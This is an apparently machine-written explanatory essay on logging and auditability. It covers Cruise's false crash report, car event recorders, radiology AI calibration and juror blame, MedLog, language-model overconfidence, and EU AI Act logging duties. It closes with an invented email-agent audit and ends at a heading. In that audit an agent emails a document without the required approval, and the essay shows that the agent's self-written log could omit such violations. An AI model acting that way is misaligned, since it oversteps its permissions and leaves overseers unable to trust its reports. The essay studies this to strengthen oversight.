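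Quinn Emanuel's lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but they found gaps in Cruise's records of what its own staff had seen and done. A database recorded which employees had opened the incident file, but not whether they had looked at the photographs that showed the car had moved. Technical analysis couldn't establish which video Cruise had played to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation also couldn't determine exactly what the remote assistance team saw that evening. In notes from an earlier internal interview, one remote operator recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", but Quinn Emanuel never managed to speak to that person.

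The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. That finding calls for caution because the firm interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also points out that the firm's clients were both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, whose internal discussions the report doesn't cover.

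Ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission deserves more weight than the finding of the law firm Cruise had hired, because it went against the company's interest. But companies sometimes admit a charge to avoid a trial, and the admission doesn't show what any particular employee intended.

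The fines were small for a company of this size. Cruise paid $500,000 in the criminal case, under an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company violates the terms within three years. NHTSA's civil penalty was $1.5 million. The California commission fined Cruise $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) breaks down as the maximum $7,500 a day for the 15 days Cruise withheld information. Losing its California permit for driverless cars cost the company far more. Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

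### What an ordinary crash recorder holds

Most new cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data when the car crashes. The US rule requires these recorders to save speed, accelerator use and brake use for the five seconds before impact, along with the change in speed during the crash, seat belt use and airbag timing. In December 2024 NHTSA extended the five-second window to 20 seconds for later models. The rule does not require recorders to save the date, the time of day or whether any driver assistance was on.

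The recorder's data is easier to access than most other vehicle data. Manufacturers must make a tool for reading the recorder commercially available, and a 2015 federal law made the data the property of the car's owner or lessee. But the legal definition of the recorder excludes audio and video, and the tool requirement does not cover the most informative parts of Tesla's file, such as the video and the Autopilot data.

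### The events that UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while the person at the wheel does something else. A forum hosted by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, wrote the regulation, which took effect in January 2021. A revision in force since January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. The United States doesn't take part in the agreement behind the regulation. The regulation wouldn't cover Tesla's Autopilot anyway, because the driver has to keep watching the road.

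Any car with such a system must have a data storage system for automated driving, which logs each of these events whether or not there is a crash.

| Event | What the entry distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Activation | |
| Deactivation | driver used the off switch, steered, accelerated or braked |
| Request for the driver to take over | planned event, unplanned event, driver unresponsive, driver absent or unbelted, system failure, driver pressed the brake or accelerator |
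| Reduction or suppression of the driver's input | |
| Emergency manoeuvre | start, end |
| Collision | trigger of the event data recorder, collision detected |
| Minimum-risk manoeuvre (an automatic stop when the driver doesn't take over) | start |
| Severe failure | of the system, of the vehicle |
| Lane change (since 2023) | start, end, abandonment |

Each entry must have a date and a time recorded to the nearest second, accurate to within one second, and the software version running at that moment must be identifiable. If several entries share a time, the record must preserve their order. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. A footnote recommends room for 2,500 entries, or roughly six months of use. The data must be protected against tampering and survive a serious crash and a loss of power, and investigators must be able to read them through a standard port. Such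 access would have made the work of the Tesla victims' lawyers much easier, at least for the events on the list.

Even a short list like this needs exact definitions. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) describes a proposal to clarify the entry for an abandoned lane change. The entry would refer to the manoeuvre, in which the car crosses the lane marking, rather than the whole procedure, which begins when the indicator comes on. Without that clarification, two manufacturers could have logged the same drive differently.

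Under the regulation, national law determines who can access the data. Germany, for example, requires the car's owner to arrange for the data to go to anyone who needs them to pursue or defend a claim after a crash. It also requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if there was an accident.

### Control is easier to establish than soundness

A car's record might show activation at 18:02:10, a takeover request at 18:31:04 because of an unplanned event, and a collision at 18:31:09, with no deactivation in between. In that case, the system was driving when the car crashed. It had asked the driver to take over five seconds earlier, but under the regulation the system must keep driving after such a request, and normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins a minimum-risk stop. If the record is complete, a court could determine from these three entries whether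 the driver or the system was in control.

The same lines don't show what the car detected, how far away it was, or whether braking earlier would have helped. They would be identical whether a lorry had shed its load a moment before the crash or the car had spent ten seconds driving towards a stationary vehicle in plain view, although the system's driving may have been sound in the first case and almost certainly wasn't in the second. If the Cruise car had carried only this kind of record, investigators would have had an entry for a collision and perhaps one for the stop that followed, but no record of the mistaken side-impact classification, the position of the leg or the error in the map.

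Recording times only to the second also limits what the record can establish about a handover. If the driver's takeover is logged at 18:31:08 and the crash at 18:31:09, the driver may have had almost two seconds to react or only a few hundredths of a second. The entries would correctly show that the driver was in control at impact, but a reader could easily conclude that the driver was at fault. A reader could make the same mistake about the Key Largo crash, because Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before it.

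In January 2026, UNECE's working party on automated vehicles approved a much broader draft regulation, covering automated driving systems in general, for its parent forum to vote on that June. Under the draft, a manufacturer needs a safety management system that passes an audit, a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough), test results, and a process for monitoring its cars on the road and reporting problems. New UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force after countries receive formal notice, so this one can't bind manufacturers before about the start of 2027.

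Unlike a list of events, a safety case would help with soundness, because the manufacturer has to write down its assumptions before anyone is hurt. For the Cruise car, an assessor could have asked what evidence supported pulling over after a side impact, and how the software was supposed to confirm that nobody was underneath. But the manufacturer submits its safety case to the authority that approves the car, and an injured pedestrian would probably still need a court order to read it.

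## Radiology software: recorded probabilities and how errors are judged

Software that reads medical scans often records its uncertainty as a number, whereas in Uber's log from Tempe the only sign of uncertainty was the changing labels. A program that looks for bleeding in the brain might log "bleeding, 0.9" with the scan's reference number and the time. If the patient comes to harm, lawyers and doctors will want to know whether that number was right and whether somebody should have acted on it, but they can't tell from the entry alone.

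### What a logged 0.9 means

A probability of 0.9 means that, among many scans with that score, about nine in ten should show bleeding. If a later scan finds none, the entry may still have been right, since about one in ten such scans should show no bleeding. A single case can refute only a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so an auditor has to collect many entries and compare them with what doctors eventually found.

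Software is calibrated if this comparison works out at every level, so that a share p of the findings it logs at probability p prove correct. Take 100 findings logged at 0.9, of which 78 prove correct. Calibrated software would get about 90 right, give or take some luck. The standard error measures how far luck typically moves the share correct:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

The gap between the logged probability of 0.90 and the observed accuracy of 0.78 is 0.12, or four standard errors. Calibrated software would have accuracy this low only about three times in 10,000, so the program's logged probability of 0.9 is almost certainly too high. With ten findings and eight correct, the standard error would be about 0.095, and a gap of 0.10 would be very weak evidence of miscalibration.

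The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, and 100 scans of the same 20 patients would carry less information than scans of 100 different patients. It also requires knowing the truth in every case. Doctors tend to follow up alarms more thoroughly than all-clears, so a hospital may know the truth for many cases scored 0.9 but for almost none scored 0.05.

A program can be well calibrated without being useful. If 10% of a hospital's scans show bleeding, a program that logs a probability of 0.1 for every scan is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which scans show bleeding.

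### Doubt about the patient and doubt about the input

Suppose a program gives two brain scans the same score of 0.6 for bleeding. The first scan has a faint grey patch of a kind that appeared often in the training data, where 60% of such patches were bleeding. The diagnosis is uncertain because of chance, since patients whose scans look alike can have different conditions. The second scan comes from a new machine whose images look unlike anything in the training data, and 0.6 is just what the program's formula happens to produce. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. A doctor can reasonably treat the first score as a probability but should read the second scan without using its score, yet the log entries for the two scans are identical.

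A score can hide the fact that an input was unfamiliar, as an experiment with chest X-rays shows. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on yes-or-no questions about X-rays, then replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. A classifier that uses only the image still marked the finding as present in 84% of cases, and in 77% when random noise replaced the cat. The classifier converts any image into a probability for each finding and cannot indicate that the image isn't of a chest. Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model that takes images and text, declined to answer 1,599 of the 1,852 cat questions, usually on the grounds that the picture showed no chest.

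Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the part of each X-ray that radiologists had marked as showing the finding. Some correct answers changed, but the systems had been no more confident in those answers than in the rest. A high confidence score is therefore poor evidence that a system used the relevant part of the image. Hospitals need a separate check on whether the input resembles the training data, and the log should record its result.

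### When a small probability is enough to act

Even a well-calibrated probability from a familiar kind of scan doesn't settle whether a decision was sound, because that also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of bleeding. If the software raises an alert, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, at the cost of a false alarm. If it stays silent, it is wrong with probability p, at the cost of a miss. Alerting has the lower expected cost when

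p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Suppose the log shows p = 0.08 and no alert. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05, and the software should have raised an alert. If a miss is 9 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/10, or 0.10, and not alerting was correct. Out of 100 scans with this score, 8 show bleeding. Alerting on all of them produces 92 false alarms, or 92 units of harm if each false alarm counts as one. Alerting on none produces 8 misses, or 8 × 19 = 152 units in the first case and 8 × 9 = 72 in the second.

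The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the alert leads to. If a radiologist just takes another look, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If it leads doctors to withhold a clot-dissolving drug from a stroke patient, it can cause permanent disability, and the threshold should be much higher. An auditor therefore has to find out who set the threshold, what they thought an alert would lead to and how they weighed the harms. Whether an alert was warranted also depends on calibration. If only 4% of findings logged at 0.08 are real, not alerting was right even with the threshold at 0.05.

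### How mock jurors judged a missed finding

Most malpractice cases concern decisions that turned out badly for the patient. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how people judge such cases. They recruited 1,334 adults in the United States (Cheng and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. The patient or the family was suing. Each participant answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

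The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff in each version.

| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; participants learn that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
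| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; participants learn that 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The 1% is the software's false omission rate, the share of the scans it calls clear that contain an abnormality. The 50% is its false discovery rate, the share of the scans it flags that contain none.

The radiologist missed the same abnormality in every version, but the share siding with the plaintiff rose by 17 percentage points in the brain case and 14 in the lung case when the AI had correctly flagged it. When the AI had also missed it, that share was not significantly different from the version without AI.

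Some extra blame for overruling a flag is reasonable, because a radiologist with a flag has more information than one working alone. How much more depends on how often the flags are right, and participants who didn't know the error rate seem to have assumed that the flags were usually right. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people fall into thinking that "AI is magic".

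Disclosing error rates had a large effect for the brain bleed but an uncertain one for lung cancer. If the lung groups were of equal size, each had about 136 people, so the drop from 78.7% to 73.1% is only about one standard error, and the drop from 63.5% to 56.4% is not much more than that.

It is also unclear whether participants used the error rates correctly. If half of all flags are real, a flagged scan's probability of bleeding is far above a threshold of 0.05, which is a strong reason to look again. A false omission rate of 1% does not by itself show that a program is useful, because if only 1% of scans contain bleeding, a program that calls every scan clear has the same rate. AuntMinnie quotes the researchers' explanation that hearing about the AI's errors makes people more willing to accept that a careful radiologist will sometimes err too.

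### Hindsight, and the limits of a written case

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once you know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. The 2016 article *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on its effect in court. Berlin wrote that once somebody points out an abnormality and lay jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist who missed it. A stored AI flag could make this worse, since it is written evidence that the abnormality was detectable.

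Bernstein and colleagues' experiment can't measure how much of the blame came from hindsight, because every participant knew the abnormality was there. A group that judged the radiologist's decision without knowing the outcome would have helped. With a false discovery rate of 50%, there is one false flag for every correct one. Radiologists are right to overrule the false flags, but no one sues them for it, so jurors never see those cases.

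*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI flag. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result in view, 74.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions but took more care in the second, and a log of both readings would prove that. Reading every scan twice takes time, though, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

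Participants in these experiments read a short description and answered one question, while real jurors hear testimony from experts on both sides and deliberate together. The experiments are good evidence that AI output and error rates can change how people judge a radiologist, but the percentages don't predict real verdicts. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) notes that they may not apply at all in countries where court-appointed experts decide liability.

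Fear of being judged this way may already affect how radiologists work. The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023) describes an earlier study by Bernstein and Baird's group, in which radiologists agreed with the AI more often if they knew the hospital would keep the AI's result in the patient's file. As a result, they missed more cancers and more often reported cancers that weren't there. Hospitals still need to keep the AI's output to check its calibration, but they could keep it separately from the patient's file.

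### MedLog, field by field

The error rates in the experiment were invented. To measure real ones, a hospital has to record what its software predicted and what happened to the patients. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for these records, called MedLog, with one record for each time an AI model runs. The right-hand column below is an invented example for a brain scan.

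| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | time of the run, time the inputs were fetched, server, event number, MedLog version | 03:12:40, event 5521 |
| Model | exact model and version, with links to its documentation | bleed detector 3.1 |
| User | the program that made the request and, if possible, the person behind it | scan archive, for the night radiologist |
| Target | the patient or item concerned | patient 8841 |
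| Inputs | the data or prompt, or a pointer to them | link to the scan |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | reasoning text, uncertainty estimates, maps of influential image areas | probability 0.08; five separately trained copies gave 0.01 to 0.31 |
| Outputs | what staff or patients saw, with any confidence measure | no alert |
| Outcomes | later treatment and results, where known | bleeding found at 09:40 |
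| Feedback | users' ratings or comments | "small bleed missed" |

The system writes the first five fields when a run starts, so a run that fails still leaves a record, and adds the others as they become available. A confidence score can go under internal artifacts or outputs. If a hospital skips the optional internal artifacts field, its log might show only "no alert", with no probability to check. In the example, that field also records wide disagreement among the five copies, which suggests the scan was unfamiliar. None of the nine fields is specifically for the alert threshold or how errors were weighed in setting it, so an auditor would have to look for these in the hospital's other documents.

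Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four health systems, though none of the trials involved radiology. In New York, it logged 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss their appointments. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening visits, but they missed 58.5%. At other times of day it predicted too many missed visits. Evening visits made up only 0.07% of the records, so this error would hardly affect an overall measure of calibration. A radiology department could similarly compare logged scores with outcomes by scanner, shift or type of patient.

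In Bern, MedLog recorded the predictions of a program that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. In records from the eight hours before a failure, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if the last blood lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. The program had partly learned to treat recent testing as a sign that doctors were worried. Staff could easily think a patient was improving when the predicted risk had fallen only because the last test was older. The investigators found the problem because their log included the age of each test result as well as the predicted risk.

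The Bern team set the alarm threshold to catch 80% of failures in old test data, a method that doesn't require anyone to state how harmful a miss or a false alarm would be. After finding that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, it suppressed alarms during that hour. The same score could then trigger an alarm for one patient and not for another, and an auditor would need to know about this policy to understand why.

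Incomplete logs can also bias the error rates. In a trial in Ho Chi Minh City, a program that monitors tetanus patients created a record only when its probability passed 50%. Such a log can show how many alarms were false but not how many patients got worse without an alarm. Noori and colleagues warn that hospitals which save space by logging only risky cases will have a similar problem. They also warn that no hospital log records a doctor's use of a chatbot on a personal phone.

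Outcomes also need careful interpretation because MedLog establishes the order of events but, as its designers accept, not what caused them. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of an alarm 74% of the time, compared with 60% at other times. The alarm may have prompted the test, or the doctors may have noticed the same decline on their own.

### A language model's stated confidence

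MedLog also covers language models, which can state a confidence figure when asked. Tests show that these figures carry some information. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that they are only more generated text, because a model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. That argument is a good reason to test the figures.

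*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compares the stated confidence of 11 models with their accuracy on six sets of questions. More confident answers were right more often, but confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34%, but the true chance of success was about 10%.

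*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions each. It measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Averaged across models, it was 0.041 for questions about skin but 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a hospital can't judge from one overall figure how far to trust a model in a given specialty. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested older models that explained radiology to patients and found almost no correlation between confidence and accuracy. The highest was 0.124, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

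The most accurate model isn't always the best calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that someone would average by guessing among four options and always stating 25%. The best two scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

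Later models' probabilities are still far off on difficult work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its probabilities averaged 62%, but it settled 10% of the problems. It tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it settled, so the numbers were better for ranking problems than as probabilities. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, the six highest-ranked entries with a published calibration error had errors of 20 to 51 percentage points.

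Training can improve calibration, but perhaps only on familiar material. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions like those in the training data, the predictions tracked the models' actual accuracy. On other subjects they tracked only how consistently a model chose the same answer, so a model that reliably makes the same mistake would still predict success. As with other unfamiliar inputs, a reader cannot detect this problem from a single confidence figure.

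A hospital could also log the probabilities that a model computes for each piece of text as it writes. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these gave better Brier scores than stated confidence for every model it tested, though the two scores for GPT-4o were close (0.09 against 0.10). Many companies don't give customers these probabilities, in which case stated confidence may be all a hospital can record.

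How useful a recorded probability is depends heavily on the model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the source material was clean and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. On clean material, 123 of its answers were in that range, with an average confidence of 98.5%, but about 21 were wrong. A rule that sends an answer to a doctor only when confidence is below 90% would have missed all of these errors.

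## The EU logging duty, tested on an email agent

The hospitals that tried MedLog chose to keep such a log. The European Union's AI Act will soon require the makers and users of high-risk AI systems to keep logs. Some systems are classed as high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device. Annex I of the Act lists the product laws concerned, and will probably cover much radiology software. Other systems are classed as high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or identifying people remotely by their faces.

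The Act doesn't explain how to use a log to check what a company claims about its system. Zhao works through such a check for an invented firm whose AI agent sends emails. An email agent may well not be high-risk, since that depends on its use, but the case is a good test of what legally required logging could establish.

### What the Act requires

The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its everyday operation.

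Article 12 lists specific fields for only one use, remote biometric identification. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For everything else, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must decide which events are relevant. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated cars, is much more specific. It names each event that must be recorded and requires protection against tampering, which Article 12 doesn't mention.

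Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Some purposes call for a longer period, but a company could lawfully have deleted entries from early March by the time an auditor asks for them in October. Both articles cover only logs that the high-risk system itself generates. A separate mail server's record of the same events probably falls outside both duties, although it may be more useful.

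The oversight duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is mostly about design. The provider must build the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 adds that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Article 12 doesn't expressly require a record of human approval for any other kind of system.

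None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It left the wording of all four articles unchanged and attributed the delay to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For some Annex I products, the European Commission may limit parts of the Act, including Article 12, where the law governing the product protects people at least as well.

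The missing standards matter because they are supposed to supply the detail. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU's Official Journal publishes a standard, following it creates a presumption of conformity, so regulators start from the assumption that the company complies. Two logging standards are on the way:

- **ISO/IEC 24970** is the international one. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. It had reached its final draft by June 2026, as Adam Leon Smith (2026) reported, and on 28 August it entered the stage that covers the final vote. Early in 2026, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave June 2027 as the publication date for the European version.
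- **prEN 18229-1** is its European counterpart, which applies to every sector. The standards bodies sent the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to their members for comment in May 2026. By 29 September they listed it as "Under Approval".

### Five questions for an auditor, and one missing field

Standards will probably tell companies what to log, but an auditor has to ask what a log must contain to support a verdict. *Auditable Agents*, an April 2026 paper by Yi Nian, Yue Zhao and colleagues, divides this requirement into five dimensions, each of which can fail while the other four hold.

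| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log has a database call but not the query or the data it returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log has an email but not the earlier version that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the action complied? | The log has no field for approvals |
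| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log has agent B's action but not agent A's instruction to B |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Staff can edit the log without leaving a trace |

In the database example, the log covers the action because it has an entry for it, but nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. The blocked email matters because, if the log shows only the email that went out, a reworded second attempt looks the same as a clean first attempt. If a log shows no retry, there may have been none, or the software may not record them. Explicit entries for the start and end of each phase might resolve this, but the paper treats it as an open problem.

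Policy checkability concerns rules that a program could apply, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". Applied to a log, such a rule has three possible results: comply, violate and undecidable. The paper proves that a single missing field can make a rule undecidable. Let F be the set of fields that a rule π needs, and let S be the set of recorded steps that could help decide it. If some field f in F is missing from every step in S, then

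π(log) = ⊥

where ⊥ means undecidable.

Suppose an agent's log holds 10,000 emails, each with a time, a recipient and an attachment, but nothing about approval. Nobody can tell from this log whether the agent obeyed a rule that a person must approve external emails, that a manager must approve large attachments, or that nobody may approve their own request. The missing field makes all such approval rules undecidable, and another million entries of the same kind wouldn't help. This result requires the field to be missing from every relevant step. If the log records approvals as separate events, these rules can still be decided. The paper calls the result consequential but "not a deep result", which seems fair.

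Delay is a weak reason for leaving such fields out. *Auditable Agents* reports on a gate that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the call and the decision. The gate added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. It wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records were weakest on responsibility, because they identified the agent that made the call but not everyone upstream who had delegated the task.

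### Making the firm's promise checkable

*Auditable Agents* assesses one action at a time, but companies usually make claims about all of an agent's actions. In Zhao's example, a firm's agent reads the folder for one client matter, summarises it and emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

Nobody can check that sentence as written, because it doesn't specify a period, what counts as approval or where the evidence is. Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The records must also be obtainable. "Our agent is safe" doesn't meet these conditions, so it can't be audited whatever the logs contain. Zhao's approach comes from an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts,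 which has practitioners check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept a job.

The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires each such email to be covered by a grant, which is a permission that a separate authorisation server issues and records. The grant must list the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

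Three records bear on the claim.

| Record | Writer | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | the agent | what the agent recorded sending, and any grant or confirmation it cites |
| Grant log | the authorisation server | which account approved what, and when |
| Delivery log | the mail gateway, which every external email must pass | what left the firm, with a hash that the gateway computed itself |

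The verdict is "contradicted" if the records show that the agent sent an email in breach of P-7. If the breach is a missing grant, this verdict also requires a complete grant log for the relevant period. The verdict is "supported" only if evidence shows that the records captured every relevant email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor must name the record that would have helped.

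This claim is narrower than the firm's promise, which might have led a customer to expect more. It covers only emails with attachments, and approval of a whole batch is enough to satisfy it.

### Five states of evidence

Zhao takes the claim through five states of evidence, A to E.

In case A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lists the tools it may use and the settings for its approval step. The configuration allows the agent to email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor can't determine whether the claim is true, because the configuration records what the agent could do and the claim is about what it did in March.

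In case B, the agent logged an email, tx-19, on 4 March and cited grant g-5531. The server had recorded at 10:02:11 that the account user:alvarez approved this grant for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15 with a matching hash. The three records match, and this email complied with P-7. To settle the claim about March, the auditor still has to match every other delivery to a grant.

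In case C, the agent emailed an attachment to press@example.net on 6 March. Its log for this email, tx-23, includes a confirmation that user:alvarez gave in the agent's chat window, but cites no grant. The gateway confirms the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant covering the email. The email violated P-7, which contradicts the claim about March.

**D. Lost log.** For email tx-31, the agent's log cites no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving data to new storage. No surviving record shows a grant, but one may have existed, so this email should be classed as undecidable rather than as a violation.

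**E. A signed log is missing an email.** The agent's log is signed, hash-chained and passes verification. It records three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The fourth email also has no grant, but the claim covers only emails that the agent sent, so this email is undecidable until other evidence, such as a record of which program connected to the gateway, identifies the sender.

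The gateway delivered both the press email and the fourth email, and neither had a grant. Of the two, the agent's own log records sending only the press email. An entry that counts against its writer is usually good evidence, as was Cruise's admission that it had filed a false report.

State D gives firms an incentive to lose their grant logs, because a firm that loses its log avoids a finding of violation for that hour. Zhao proposes reporting the loss as a separate record-keeping failure. That helps only if somebody penalises the failure, and the AI Act's retention duties probably don't cover an authorisation server that isn't part of the high-risk system.

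The firm could avoid most of these problems. Zhao suggests that the agent attach an identifier to every email, that the gateway record which program sent it, and that an outsider hold a checkpoint (a recent fingerprint) of the agent's log. The gateway could also check for a grant before delivering any email, which would have stopped the one to the press.

### Why support needs a second writer

Zhao proves that an agent's own log can never be enough to support a claim like this one. The proof assumes that the agent and the team that runs it write their own log, and that they may leave out actions but never record one the agent didn't take. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent's team can't alter those records. A method for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim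 or "contradicted" for a true one.

The first step, the same-records lemma, compares two possible histories of March. In one, the agent sent emails a and b, each with a valid grant, so the claim is true. In the other, it also sent email c without a grant and left it out of the log, so the claim is false. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only that log must give the same verdict for each. Since "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, a sound method must return "undecidable".

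For any log an agent produces, there is a possible history with the same log and one extra, unrecorded violation. If the claim is already false, "supported" is the wrong verdict. If it is true, adding the hidden violation makes it false without changing anything the auditor reads, so the lemma applies. An auditor who has only the agent's log can therefore never soundly return "supported". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the log don't change this, just as they couldn't reveal the alarm that the infusion pump never logged.

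The auditor can tell the two histories apart if a second system, such as the gateway, recorded email c. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a log kept outside the software running the agent revealed all 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a hash chain over that software's own log revealed none.

Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than proving it, because the claim covers every email and one violation makes it false. If the records establish that the agent sent a particular email, and a complete grant log has no grant for it, then the claim must be false, whether or not other entries are missing.

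The proof is valid, but real systems may not fit the model. Agents can log actions that they never took. This hardly matters for the press email, because the gateway confirmed the delivery. A bigger concern is that the grant log may be incomplete, since Shaw's tests showed that a database can lose entries in a crash and still pass verification. Numbering the grants consecutively would help, because a lost entry would leave a gap. The gateway and the authorisation server belong to the same firm as the agent, so although they are independent of the team that runs the agent, a suspicious customer might not consider them independent of the firm's management.

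A second writer can also miss events, because it records only what reaches it. If the agent sends a document through a file-sharing site, the gateway has no record of it. Zhao therefore presents the conditions as necessary for support but does not claim they are sufficient.

### Why a logged click is not an authorisation

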